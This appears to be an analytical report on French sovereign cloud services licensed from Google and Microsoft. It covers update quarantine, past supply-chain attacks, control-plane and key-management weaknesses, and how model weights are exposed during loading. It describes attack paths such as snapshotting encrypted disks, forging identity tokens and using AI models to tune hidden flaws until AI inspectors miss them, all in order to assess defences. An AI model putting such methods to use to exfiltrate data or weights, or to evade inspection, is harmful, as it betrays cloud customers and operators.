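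Reporting a flaw also tells the vendor what the inspectors can find. The Huawei centre normally informed the NCSC, the phone companies and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases of national importance, the British side could withhold full details from Huawei while the networks were being protected, and it did so in 2019. S3NS would face the same choice if it found a serious flaw in Google's code, because it would probably need Google's help to fix the flaw.

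### AI as an inspector

AI systems have become much better at finding vulnerabilities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition in which the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, which is close to the problem an inspector faces. In the final in August 2025, the competing systems together found 54 of the 70 planted vulnerabilities (77%) and wrote patches for 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

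Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for careful code review. Later that month, Strubel told the inquiry that ANSSI had no access to Mythos. He saw the model as part of a steady improvement that would continue with other developers' models, and he wants certification to take AI inspection into account.

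These tools could help S3NS a great deal, mainly by finding accidental flaws, which nobody has designed to escape detection. A model can read thousands of changes a day, and S3NS has access to the source code, an advantage over outsiders who see only binaries.

Someone hiding a flaw on purpose can use the same models to test the code before release, rewriting it until the models no longer detect the flaw. DARPA's 77% would then be a poor guide to the chance of catching it, because the attacker would submit only a flaw that had already passed the test. Google would be especially well placed to test code this way because it builds leading AI models. S3NS could make this harder by keeping its inspection tools and instructions secret, or by using models from several developers. Strubel warned that Europe could become dependent on whoever supplies the inspection tools, though he thought European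 companies could soon offer comparable ones.

S3NS can keep every software version it has received and scan it again with newer AI models, so a hidden flaw that passes inspection now could still be found later. This might deter a company that fears exposure, but it would do less to deter an intelligence service that needs the flaw for only a week.

AI helps S3NS more than it helps an attacker when the flaw is accidental or the attacker is careless. S3NS's advantage is much less certain against a patient attacker with access to similar models.

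Some of the software to be inspected will be AI models, and inspectors can't work out a model's behaviour by reading source code line by line. Strubel said that no method can yet give AI systems security guarantees comparable to those for ordinary software. When a model behaves oddly, investigators often can't tell an attack from a malfunction, and fixing the model means retraining it. If Google delivers its own models to S3NS, S3NS will learn much less from inspecting them than from inspecting a storage program.

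### Certification and scoring

The English version of ANSSI's *SecNumCloud 3.2.a* standard requires an operator to be able to check that updates are authentic and harmless. The inspection system must keep logs, and auditors must be able to examine its code. The operator must also test every application before deploying it and keep a history of software versions to be able to reconstruct the whole environment as it was on a given date. That history would make it possible to rescan old versions.

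No test can prove that a large program is harmless, so in practice the requirement is to make a serious effort. The standard does not require reproducible builds or a match between source code and binary. Its regular audit programme includes a source-code review of security functions where the service has "internal developments", but it's unclear whether that term covers Google's code. The rules are stricter for finished applications, which need an outside audit of the source code for functions such as login and the separation of customers. This would matter for Microsoft 365 at Bleu, but not for S3NS's current qualification.

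LSTI explains that evaluators can add their own checks to ANSSI's minimum list to suit the system. A customer still learns only that ANSSI was satisfied, not how many planted flaws S3NS would catch in a test.

The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025, also uses levels and scores. It grades a provider on eight objectives, including legal control, supply chain and technology, and combines the results into a weighted total. Legal jurisdiction counts for 10%, so a provider could in theory score nothing there and still reach 90% overall. Strubel argues against scoring because a provider is either exposed to foreign law or it isn't, and a good average can hide full exposure. The framework partly addresses this objection by letting a buyer set a minimum level for each objective.

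Scoring can show degrees of dependence that a pass-or-fail result leaves out, and Strubel accepts it as a supplement to certification. But a score is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. In an unofficial assessment that follows the framework, Abilian gives S3NS 94 out of 125 points for resilience to a cut-off, partly because S3NS quarantines and validates updates. Abilian marks its confidence in that figure as low.

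## Past attacks through trusted updates, and whether quarantine would have stopped them

To steal something through a software update, an attacker has to get malicious code onto the customers' machines, have it act there, and have it send back what it finds. S3NS's quarantine is meant to prevent the first step. Several well-documented incidents show the kinds of update it would have to catch.

### SolarWinds

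SolarWinds is a US company whose Orion program monitors large computer networks. Intruders broke into the company in 2019 and later planted malicious code on the machine that built Orion. During each build, this code swapped one source file for an altered copy, then put the original back. So the developers saw nothing odd in their source code, and SolarWinds signed the altered program with its own key. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

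Up to 18,000 customers installed the malicious updates, which SolarWinds began sending out in March 2020. The hidden code did nothing for up to two weeks. It then checked for signs of a test machine or certain security tools, and stopped if it found either. Otherwise it contacted an outside server, using messages that looked like Orion's ordinary usage reports. The attackers chose the victims that interested them and, by US officials' count, went on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

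The security company FireEye exposed the attack in December 2020, almost nine months after the first malicious updates, while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. One clue was a second phone registered to an employee's account. Other organisations had noticed strange traffic from their Orion servers earlier that year but hadn't traced it to the update.

If S3NS had run this update in quarantine for a few days and compared it with the previous version, it would have seen no difference in behaviour. Quarantining every component for two weeks would outlast the code's delay but leave almost 200,000 components waiting. S3NS could instead move the clocks forward in quarantine, which can activate code that is only waiting for time to pass. But code that also checks for signs of testing would stay inactive unless the quarantine environment closely resembled a real customer's system.

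Inspecting the binary would have given S3NS a better chance. The attackers added about 4,000 lines of code, by Microsoft's count, and Orion is fairly easy to turn back into readable code. A comparison with the previous version would have shown a large new block that could list running programs and contact an outside server. However, the attackers had copied the style of SolarWinds' programmers, and the block sat among many legitimate changes. A reproducible build would have revealed the tampering, because the source code in SolarWinds' repository was clean and would not have produced the binary that shipped.

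Blocking all outgoing connections from Orion servers also worked. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that a firewall configured this way would have neutralised the malware. CISA had seen victims with such firewalls, and the attackers got no further into their networks. This is good evidence for isolation, because these organisations had installed the update without noticing that it was malicious.

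### xz Utils

xz Utils is a free set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project for more than two years and gradually gained control of its releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor. The release package contained build instructions that were missing from the public source code, and these pulled malicious code out of files that looked like test data. On an affected machine, the holder of a secret key could run commands through the program that handles remote logins.

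Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks later because remote logins on his test machine took half a second too long. By then it had mainly reached trial versions of Linux, and nobody has confirmed a victim.

S3NS could not have triggered this backdoor by chance, because the backdoor reacted only to the secret key. S3NS's comparison might still have shown the slower logins, if its tools measure login time. Someone would then have had to investigate a half-second delay, as Freund did. A team receiving thousands of changed components a day might well attribute such a small delay to an ordinary bug.

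Comparing the release package with the public source code would have revealed the extra instructions. But Linux packages of this kind often contain automatically generated files that aren't in the source, so a difference alone wouldn't have looked suspicious.

Delay did protect people here. The Linux versions that most companies run on their servers adopt new releases of such tools only after months of testing, so they never included the backdoored version. Waiting carried little risk for them because the new version of xz Utils fixed no urgent security hole.

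### Axios and LiteLLM

Strubel gave the Assemblée nationale two recent examples of attacks on open-source components. One was Axios, which JavaScript programs use to exchange data with websites. The other appears in the transcript as "LightLLM", the name of a different project. Strubel almost certainly meant LiteLLM, which gives companies access to many suppliers' AI models through one interface. Attackers had compromised LiteLLM five weeks before he spoke.

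The attack on Axios began with a deception of its main maintainer that included impersonation and a fake Slack workspace, according to the project's own account, cited in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026). The attacker used the maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions on 31 March 2026. Datadog Security Labs reports that they were available for about three hours. Developers and their automated systems download Axios more than 100 million times a week, and SANS, a security training organisation, estimated that there may have been 600,000 installations in that time.

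All 85 source files in the malicious version of Axios were identical to those in the previous version, according to Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack*. The only change was a new line in the list of packages Axios needs, which added a package that downloaded a remote-control program during installation. Someone who read only the Axios source files would have approved the update, but S3NS's method of comparing versions should have caught it easily, since the new package tried to contact an outside server straight away.

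LiteLLM's attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to get a token that let them publish as LiteLLM. S3NS's own inspection tools pose a similar risk because they also need updates and handle every incoming file. PyPI, which runs the main public index of Python packages, counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions on 24 March and took 2 hours and 32 minutes to block them (*Incident Report*, 2026). In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff, put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI controlled the downloads and published a breakdown of the time.

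A user discovered the attack when his computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that a bug made the malware keep starting new copies of itself. S3NS would almost certainly have noticed a test machine crashing this way. If the attackers had written better code, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Trend Micro argues that nobody would have noticed it at all, which is probably too strong, since security researchers regularly scan PyPI for malware.

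The second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, looks more like SolarWinds. LiteLLM had tightened its release process after the March attack, but on 21 October its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced the attack to a master key that had ended up in a public repository in May. The company removed the file containing the key at the time but never revoked the key itself (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). In October the attacker used it to take control of all LiteLLM's code repositories.

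The malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes and in ready-made container images for almost an hour longer (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). Unlike the SolarWinds code, it made little effort to hide. It ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, collected passwords and keys, and sent them to an outside address. Martin reports that it was downloaded about 49,000 times and that, within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

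We therefore can't judge from a valid signature how hard an attack will be to detect. SolarWinds and LiteLLM both signed malicious updates through their normal release systems, but S3NS would probably have caught the LiteLLM version within minutes of running it.

### Waiting for someone else to notice

PyPI suggests that developers wait before installing a new release, for example for three days. A three-day wait would have kept out all the malicious versions of Axios and LiteLLM. Waiting works because other people install the new version first and report problems. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM in March, the first 79 minutes after the upload.

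S3NS gets the same benefit if Google has already run an update in its own data centres for some time. Google would have a good chance of noticing a crash or a strange connection before the update reached France. But an attacker inside Google's pipeline could send an altered version to S3NS alone. Nobody else would have that version, so nobody else could report it, however long S3NS waited. S3NS could guard against this by comparing the hashes of its updates with those that Google's other partners receive, but Thales doesn't mention such a check.

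Customers can also install malicious packages themselves. Thales describes how S3NS intercepts Google's updates, but not any check on what customers install on their own virtual machines. A hospital on S3NS that downloaded a compromised version of LiteLLM from PyPI would have bypassed the quarantine. The malware could have read any model weights on the same machine, and any S3NS passwords there would also have been at risk.

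Customers can reduce this risk by fixing the exact version of every package they use. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image in March were not affected because its package versions were fixed, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version each time.

Even when an attack is discovered quickly, a lot of cleanup remains. Strubel said that after such attacks it is very hard to find every product that has reused the affected code. The problem is growing because attackers no longer target only one package at a time. LiteLLM describes a single campaign in May 2026 that published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages.

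### CrowdStrike

The faulty update that Strubel recalled from just before the Paris Olympics evidently came from CrowdStrike, a US company whose security software watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a file of new detection rules that crashed Windows computers and kept many of them from restarting. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

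CrowdStrike's automated check had a bug and approved a faulty file, which then went to customers everywhere at once. No attacker was involved. Some customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind, but that setting applied only to the program, not its rule files, so their computers crashed too.

S3NS would have caught the faulty file if it had tested it on a single Windows machine in quarantine. Inspecting binaries would not have helped much, because the file contained data rather than a program. An operator therefore has to quarantine configuration and data files as well as programs, even when they look harmless and arrive several times a day.

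A staged rollout is the other defence. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of its customers first and waited an hour, it would have crashed perhaps 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike introduced staged rollouts for these files afterwards. Staged rollouts work well against faults that show up immediately, but they would have done little against the SolarWinds code, which would have shown no sign of trouble during a rollout shorter than two weeks.

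Strubel said France suffered less than other countries partly because it depended less on the leading product. By contrast, all customers of S3NS's licensed cloud depend on the same Google software, so a fault that got through quarantine could affect them all unless S3NS installed the update in stages.

### What isolation would have stopped

Most of these attackers needed a connection between the infected machine and the outside world.

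| Incident | Time until discovery or withdrawal | Check most likely to catch it | Outside connection needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Almost nine months | Rebuilding from source | Yes, to receive orders and send data |
| xz Utils, 2024 | About five weeks | Comparing the package with public source code | Yes, but inward |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | Running the file | No |
| Axios, 2026 | About three hours | Comparing versions | Yes, to fetch the malicious program |
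| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About two and a half hours | Running the program | Yes, to send stolen passwords |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Under two hours | Running the program | Yes, to send stolen passwords |

If malicious code like that used in the Axios or LiteLLM attacks had reached the core of an isolated cloud, it would have run but achieved little. The Axios package could not have downloaded its remote-control program, and the LiteLLM malware could not have sent out the passwords it stole. The failed attempts would also have warned the operator. The SolarWinds messages would have been harder to spot if mixed in with the operating data that the cloud sends to its licensor.

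The size of model weights also helps defenders. A large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, which are much harder to hide in ordinary traffic than a password sent in one short message.

The xz backdoor is different because the attacker had to connect to it. An isolated cloud would keep out a stranger on the internet, but not an administrator with the secret key. A customer's virtual machine might also be able to reach the infected server if the operator had not separated its networks properly.

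Isolation does not protect against code that only destroys. In June 2017 attackers used the update server of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to spread malware known as NotPetya. It permanently scrambled data on thousands of companies' computers, and the US government put the damage at about $10 billion. An isolated cloud would not contact that server directly, but once NotPetya was running, it needed no instructions from outside.

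### Crude attacks and patient ones

Quarantine should work best against crude, noisy or faulty updates. S3NS's quarantine would very probably have stopped the CrowdStrike file and the malicious versions of Axios and LiteLLM, because each caused trouble or contacted an outside server soon after installation.

It is harder to say how well quarantine works against patient attackers. The SolarWinds code would have passed a short behavioural test, but someone could have found it by reading the binary. Jia Tan was even more patient, but the backdoor was slow enough to be noticed. Almost everyone who could have detected these two attacks failed to. S3NS inspects updates more closely than most of SolarWinds' customers did, so it would have had a better chance, but I would not want to rely on quarantine to protect model weights, because their theft cannot be undone.

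These cases also make quarantine look more effective than it is, because they include only attacks that someone eventually found. The attackers who compromised Axios and LiteLLM had no quarantine to get past, whereas an intelligence service targeting S3NS would expect one and prepare for it.

A public test of whether inspectors catch bad updates would be better evidence than any of these comparisons, but no one appears to have published one for S3NS, Bleu or Delos. Thales says that SecNumCloud requires regular penetration tests, yearly audits and a full review every three years, but a penetration test usually checks whether an outsider can break in, not whether inspectors would notice a bad update from Google. ANSSI could test this by arranging with Google to slip harmless altered updates into the normal flow without telling the inspectors. Some should start behaving abnormally at once, and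 at least one only after a month.

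## The control plane: identities, encryption keys and administrators

An attacker who has taken over the control plane can copy disks, add users and unlock encrypted files without a malicious update. The installed software already has these functions because customers need them.

Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records and the weights of a diagnostic model on one encrypted disk. An attacker in command of the control plane could take a snapshot, a copy of the disk at one moment, which customers normally use for backups. He could then create a new disk from the snapshot and attach it to his own virtual machine. When that machine reads the disk, the storage software sends a request to the key service, which manages encryption keys and checks whether the account has permission. The attacker has just granted that permission, so the disk opens. He can read the data without breaking the encryption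 or interrupting the hospital's own machine.

Getting the weights out may then be easier than with the malicious updates described in the last section, because customers' virtual machines can often reach the internet and it is not unusual for a customer to upload several hundred gigabytes. The attacker could also run the copied model inside the cloud and send out only its answers.

He could also reach the same data by creating a new administrator account or resetting the password of an existing one. Or he could move the hospital's running virtual machine to a server he has prepared. The move copies the machine's memory, including any data it has decrypted there. To stop the hospital from working, he could delete the disk or just the key. ANSSI accepts deleting the keys as a way for an operator to erase a departing customer's data, since nobody can read the files without the keys.

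### Writing the software and running it

Google writes most of the control plane software at S3NS, but S3NS's employees operate it. A company that runs a control plane can use all of its powers at any time, while one that only writes the software has to build the misuse in beforehand, get it past inspection and find a way to benefit from it remotely. That is much harder, but only if the operator has its own copy of the services on which everything else depends.

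| What the operator needs of its own | What it does | What an outsider in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Checks logins and issues tokens, signed digital passes that other services accept | Act as any user or administrator |
| Certificate authority | Issues the certificates that machines use to prove their identity to each other | Set up a false key service that other machines trust |
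| Key store | Holds the keys that open disks and files | Decrypt copies, or destroy the keys |
| Time service | Keeps the machines' clocks in step | Make expired tokens valid again and confuse the logs |
| Name service | Translates a server's name into its network address | Divert traffic, or stop servers from finding each other |
| Administrators' workstations | Send commands to the control plane | Send the same commands |

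The SecNumCloud standard covers nearly all of this list. ANSSI's English version requires the operator to keep administrators' accounts in a separate directory from customers' accounts. Certificates for the infrastructure must come from an authority in an EU country, and the operator must be present when that authority generates its master keys. Clocks must follow internal time sources, which may follow reliable outside sources if the network isn't isolated. Administrators must work from terminals used only for administration. The standard has no separate rule for name servers.

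It also has a broader rule that suppliers from outside the EU must have no practical ability to obtain customers' data or technical data such as the directory, certificates and access settings.

Google Cloud says that the local partner has exclusive control over identity management and authentication. It also says that "standard Google operators have no direct access". The words "standard" and "direct" may allow exceptions, and the page doesn't explain who a non-standard operator might be. Patience writes, without those qualifiers, that Google personnel have no access to PREMI3NS. Corine de Bilbao testified to the Assemblée nationale that Bleu is physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. If so, Bleu must have its own identity service, because its servers couldn't use Microsoft's to check a login.

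But a separate copy of a service still runs the licensor's code. An identity service normally accepts tokens signed with any key on a list, and S3NS can read that list and remove keys from it. A backdoor could be an extra key written into the program itself instead of the list, and S3NS could find it only by inspecting the code.

### Who holds the keys

Clouds usually encrypt in two layers. The storage software encrypts a file with a data key. The key service then encrypts the data key with a master key, and the cloud stores the encrypted data key next to the file. To open the file, the storage software sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which decrypts it with the master key and sends it back. The storage software then decrypts the file with the data key.

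Customers can choose among several arrangements for the master key, but in all of them the data key and the decrypted file end up in the cloud's memory.

With **provider-managed keys**, the operator creates and manages the master key, and the customer does nothing. This protects the hospital from someone who steals a drive or later rents the same storage space, which is the purpose ANSSI gives for requiring encryption. It doesn't restrict the operator. The licensor's code creates, stores and uses the keys, so a backdoor in that code could use them too.

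With **customer-managed keys**, the hospital creates a master key in the operator's key service, chooses which accounts may use it and can disable it. This helps protect the data from a careless employee or another customer, and the hospital can usually see when someone used the key. However, the key is still on the operator's machines, where an administrator with enough rights could change the list of permitted accounts or copy the key from memory. The licensor's code enforces the hospital's rules, so a flaw in that code could let someone bypass them.

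A **hardware security module** is a tamper-resistant device that creates the master key and never releases it. Trail of Bits' *Cloud cryptography demystified* (2024) describes Google's key service as three products behind one interface: software keys, keys in hardware security modules, and keys held by an outside provider. The modules in Google's own cloud meet level 3 of the US government's FIPS 140-2 standard, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture* (2025). Google manages the hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Protect your keys with Cloud HSM*, and customers' requests go through the ordinary key service, as Packt's *Cloud HSM* explains.

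At S3NS, the operator would manage the devices that hold the master keys. Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*, an entry in an unofficial directory, lists ANSSI-certified modules made by Thales. If that is correct, Google doesn't make these devices, though its software probably still passes requests to them.

An intruder who controls the key service can't copy the master key out of the module, but he can have the module decrypt as many data keys as he likes. Once S3NS removes him, he can't decrypt any more data keys, whereas a copied master key might stay useful for years. The operator's administrators and the licensor's key service code can make the same decryption requests.

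With **keys held outside the cloud**, the master key is in a device owned by the customer or a third company. The cloud sends that device a request whenever it needs a data key, and the owner can record or refuse the request. Eviden, a brand of the French IT group Atos, has offered this on Amazon's European cloud since March 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *Eviden KMS Now Available on AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026). S3NS sells a related service, CRYPT3NS, which adds its own encryption controls to Google's public cloud.

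This arrangement restricts the operator more than the others do. If the hospital shuts down its machines and refuses all requests, the operator can't open the disks unless it kept the data keys. But while the machines are running, the data keys are in the cloud's memory, where the operator's administrators and the licensor's hypervisor can reach them.

The outside device can't distinguish an improper request from a proper one if both arrive through the same software. Some outside key managers rely on the cloud's own identity tokens to decide who may have a key, so anyone who can forge a token can also get the key. The hospital also takes on a new risk, because it will lose access to its own records if the device or the connection fails.

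The hospital could go further and encrypt files before uploading them, keeping the keys on its own systems. The operator would then store data that it can't read. This is a good way to back up model weights, but the cloud can't run a model from the encrypted copy.

Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that SecNumCloud relies on the cloud operator to protect customers and does not protect them from the operator. He explained that a cloud needs the decryption key alongside the data to process it, so the provider can access both. Confidential computing uses hardware meant to keep data unreadable even to whoever runs the machine, but he thinks it is not yet reliable or widely usable enough to prevent this.

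His argument holds for any data that customers compute with, including the weights of a model in use. It is weaker for archives, which can stay encrypted for years. He also treats all access by the provider as equal, but an administrator who can reach the data with four commands is in a different position from one who has to capture it in memory while another company logs the key requests.

Strubel was answering cloud companies that offer encryption as a defence against foreign law, but the same reasoning applies to the licensor of a French cloud. Google's storage software and hypervisor run where both the key and the data are present, so encryption doesn't keep Google out of S3NS's data. Customers depend instead on S3NS's inspection of the code and on the isolation of the network.

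### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

An attacker who can impersonate a legitimate user doesn't need the encryption keys. After a user logs in, the identity service issues a signed token, and other services check its signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone with the signing key can make tokens for any user.

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used this method to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, links the group to the Chinese state.

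The group had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but the company was still replacing such keys by hand and stopped that year after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still valid.

Even so, a consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. Microsoft had started publishing its consumer and business keys in one list, but had not properly updated the code libraries that were supposed to tell them apart. Its email service therefore accepted a signature made with a consumer key for a government mailbox.

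The State Department noticed the intrusion first, through an alert its security team had written. The alert used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. Microsoft then examined 46 theories of how the group got the key. In September 2023 it told the public that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails. It later found no evidence of such a dump but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable, and when it finished its work, Microsoft still didn't know how or when it had lost the key.

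The stolen key opened mailboxes around the world, but it probably would not have worked in a separate national cloud, such as a French one. That cloud would have had its own signing keys and its own list of trusted keys, so it would not have been set up to accept a token signed with Microsoft's consumer key. This is about the best argument for a licensed cloud.

However, the Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft's partners also used the faulty libraries, so a licensed copy could have had the same flaw. An attacker could have exploited the flaw there only after stealing one of the copy's own keys. Bleu, which had not yet opened in 2023, now has to store and replace such keys itself, a task Microsoft failed at despite having far more experience.

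The board found that other large providers had better defences. Google redesigned its identity system after an attack in 2009 and now records as many tokens as possible in a database when it issues them. A forged token fails even if its signature is valid, because the database has no record of it. S3NS would benefit if its identity service does the same, but Google Cloud's description of the partner's identity systems isn't detailed enough to show whether it does.

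The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing with Azure Confidential VMs Following Storm-0558 Breach* (2025) reports that Microsoft moved its consumer signing service into confidential virtual machines and updated how it generates and stores keys for its public and US government clouds. The article does not list partner-run clouds among those updated. Bleu gets an improvement like this only if Microsoft includes it in the licensed version and Bleu installs it.

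The investigation also suggests that keeping logs for six months, ANSSI's general minimum, may not be enough. Microsoft suspects, without proof, that the key theft goes back to an intrusion between April and August 2021, about two years before anyone saw the forged tokens. If so, an operator that kept logs for only six months would have had none left from the intrusion by the time the tokens were found. The Cyber Safety Review Board wants providers to keep records of access to a signing key for as long as the key is in use and at least two more years.

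### The Entra ID flaw

In July 2025 a security researcher found a way into almost every tenant in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organisations. A tenant is a customer's own directory of users and permissions. More than 720,000 organisations use the service, according to Expert Insights' *Critical Entra ID Flaw Allowed Global Admin Impersonation Across All Tenants*.

Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* explains that Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act for users when communicating with one another. An old interface to Entra ID checked that such a token was genuine, but not that it came from the tenant being accessed. Mollema got a token in his own test tenant and put it inside an unsigned message that named a different tenant, and the interface accepted it.

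To attack a real organisation, he would have needed its tenant number, which is public, and the internal number of one user. Microsoft assigned user numbers in sequence, so he estimated that guessing one would take minutes to hours. He could then have looked up the organisation's chief administrators and impersonated one of them, which would have given him control of its Microsoft 365 and Azure services. He tested the steps only on tenants he was allowed to use.

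Reading a directory this way left no trace in the victim's logs. Changes were usually logged, but the entries would have looked like a real administrator's work. Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after the report and found no sign of abuse in its internal data, which is only mildly reassuring because so little of the activity produced logs. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official record of the vulnerability, gives it the maximum severity of 10. Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that it went unnoticed throughout the Secure Future Initiative, the security programme Microsoft announced in November 2023.

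Mollema had no access to a national cloud, so he couldn't test whether one would have been safe. He thinks an attack from the public cloud would probably have failed, because national clouds use their own signing keys. He also thinks one tenant in a national cloud could probably have attacked the others there, though he calls this speculation.

His reasoning seems right, and it would apply to Bleu, which presumably runs its own copy of Entra ID because Microsoft 365 and Azure depend on it. An attacker would first have had to gain access to an organisation on Bleu, which is harder than getting a test account on the public cloud. But access to one badly protected town hall would have been enough to reach the other tenants, which would be the ministries and hospitals that chose Bleu for their most sensitive data.

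Comparing each update with the previous version would not have helped, because the check was missing from old code. A reviewer with the source code might have found the omission by following a token through the old interface and looking for where the program compares the two tenants.

The repair would also have been slower. When Microsoft announced the vulnerability on 4 September, it said that customers didn't need to do anything, SecurityWeek reported. Microsoft had already repaired its own servers, but it can't repair Bleu's, so Bleu would have had to receive, test and install the fix. If Bleu had not finished by 4 September, attackers would have learned of a vulnerability that its servers still had. SecNumCloud requires operators to make their suppliers report vulnerabilities to them, but how quickly they report would depend on the contract.

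National separation therefore protects well against stolen keys but poorly against flaws in shared code. It still limits how far an attacker can get with such a flaw, because breaking into Bleu doesn't automatically give access to Delos or Microsoft's public cloud.

### The operator's own people

S3NS's administrators can use the control plane as part of their job, though presumably only some have permission to copy a customer's disk.

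ANSSI requires background checks on everyone involved in the service and stricter ones for people with elevated privileges. These are people who can increase their own rights, act without leaving a trace or alter the traces. Their employment contracts must commit them to confidentiality. The operator must also review everyone's rights each year and list the rights that no one may hold together. It could, for example, bar anyone from controlling both storage and key permissions.

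However, the operator writes this list, and the standard has no general rule that two people must approve a snapshot or a change to a key's permissions. Such a rule could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose 20 administrators can each copy a disk alone, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of being bribed, blackmailed or hacked. The chance that at least one is compromised in a given year is about 2%. If every copy needs two of the 20, an attacker must compromise at least two, and the chance of that falls to about 0.02% if the risks are independent.

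In practice the risks aren't independent, because an intruder who has taken over one workstation on an office network can often take over the next. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 got into its corporate network in 2021 through an engineer at a company it had bought, whose computer the group had already compromised when Microsoft gave him a login. SecNumCloud tries to prevent this with the dedicated terminals, two-factor logins and administration pages that nobody can open from the public internet, so that an administrator who reads a malicious email on an ordinary laptop should not put the cloud at risk.

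The operator must also send its logs to a separate physical machine, so that someone who controls a storage server can't simply erase the evidence. Staff must deal with alarms at least once a day. That may be enough to catch a person who looks at one patient's file every week, but at 10 gigabits per second, someone could copy 500 gigabytes of model weights in about seven minutes. To protect weights, the operator would need a system that automatically blocks unapproved copying, and the licensor would probably write that software.

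Customers can do some of the monitoring themselves. SecNumCloud entitles them to all logged events that concern them, but only on request. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because it checked its logs continuously, so a customer with valuable weights should ask S3NS or Bleu for a live feed of snapshots, permission changes and key use. A customer that keeps its master key outside the cloud also has a record of data key requests that the operator's administrators can't edit, and can investigate any request made when none of its own machines was loading the model.

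## How model weights are loaded, and what firmware and confidential computing protect

Before a model can answer questions, its weights must be in the memory of an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need, such as NVIDIA's H100. The weights pass through software and hardware from several companies on the way, and some of these components can read them.

Suppose an AI laboratory rents machines at S3NS to run a model with one trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up one terabyte.

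### From the disk to the accelerator

The laboratory uploads its weight files, and Google's storage software encrypts them on disk with the two layers of keys described in the last section. When the laboratory starts the model, the key service, which also runs Google's code, releases the data key, and the storage software decrypts the weights. The weights are then unencrypted in the server's main memory, where Google's hypervisor and an S3NS administrator with full control of the server can read them.

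If the laboratory encrypted the files before uploading them, the storage software couldn't read them. But the laboratory's program would have to decrypt them inside the virtual machine, where the hypervisor could read both the weights and the key.

Next, the server copies the weights to the accelerators over PCIe, the connection between a processor and the cards plugged into the same machine. This connection is normally unencrypted. NVIDIA's driver manages the copying, and NVIDIA's firmware controls the receiving end. The weights then stay readable in the accelerators' memory while the model runs, perhaps for weeks.

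An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 H100s. S3NS rents them in groups of eight, according to Patience, so the laboratory must rent 16. Their combined 1,280 gigabytes leave about 280 for the model's working data. The software gives each accelerator about a sixteenth of the weights. A thief who could read only one accelerator would get only that share, but a thief who could read the server's main memory during loading could collect all the weights as they pass through.

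Altering a model takes much less access than stealing it, because changing a small part of the weights may be enough. The laboratory can detect changed files by hashing them before upload and having its program check the hash after decryption. This won't help if someone who controls the hypervisor changes the weights after the check, or changes the checking program.

### Which models these clouds offer

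In March 2026, S3NS's customers could rent H100s and run their own models in containers. Patience reported that S3NS planned to add the core of Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models, in the second half of the year. This would include a catalogue of open models, a registry for customers' own models and a service for running them. Google's Gemini would be added to the catalogue after its launch, at an unspecified date. It is unclear whether the catalogue had opened by early December.

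Google can already deliver Gemini to data centres it doesn't run. Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud* lists Gemini among the services in Google's air-gapped product, which needs no connection to Google or the internet. StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026), an edited press release, describes Gemini running in the data centres of Cirrascale, a US cloud company. Gemini was therefore probably left out of S3NS's first catalogue for commercial, regulatory or security reasons.

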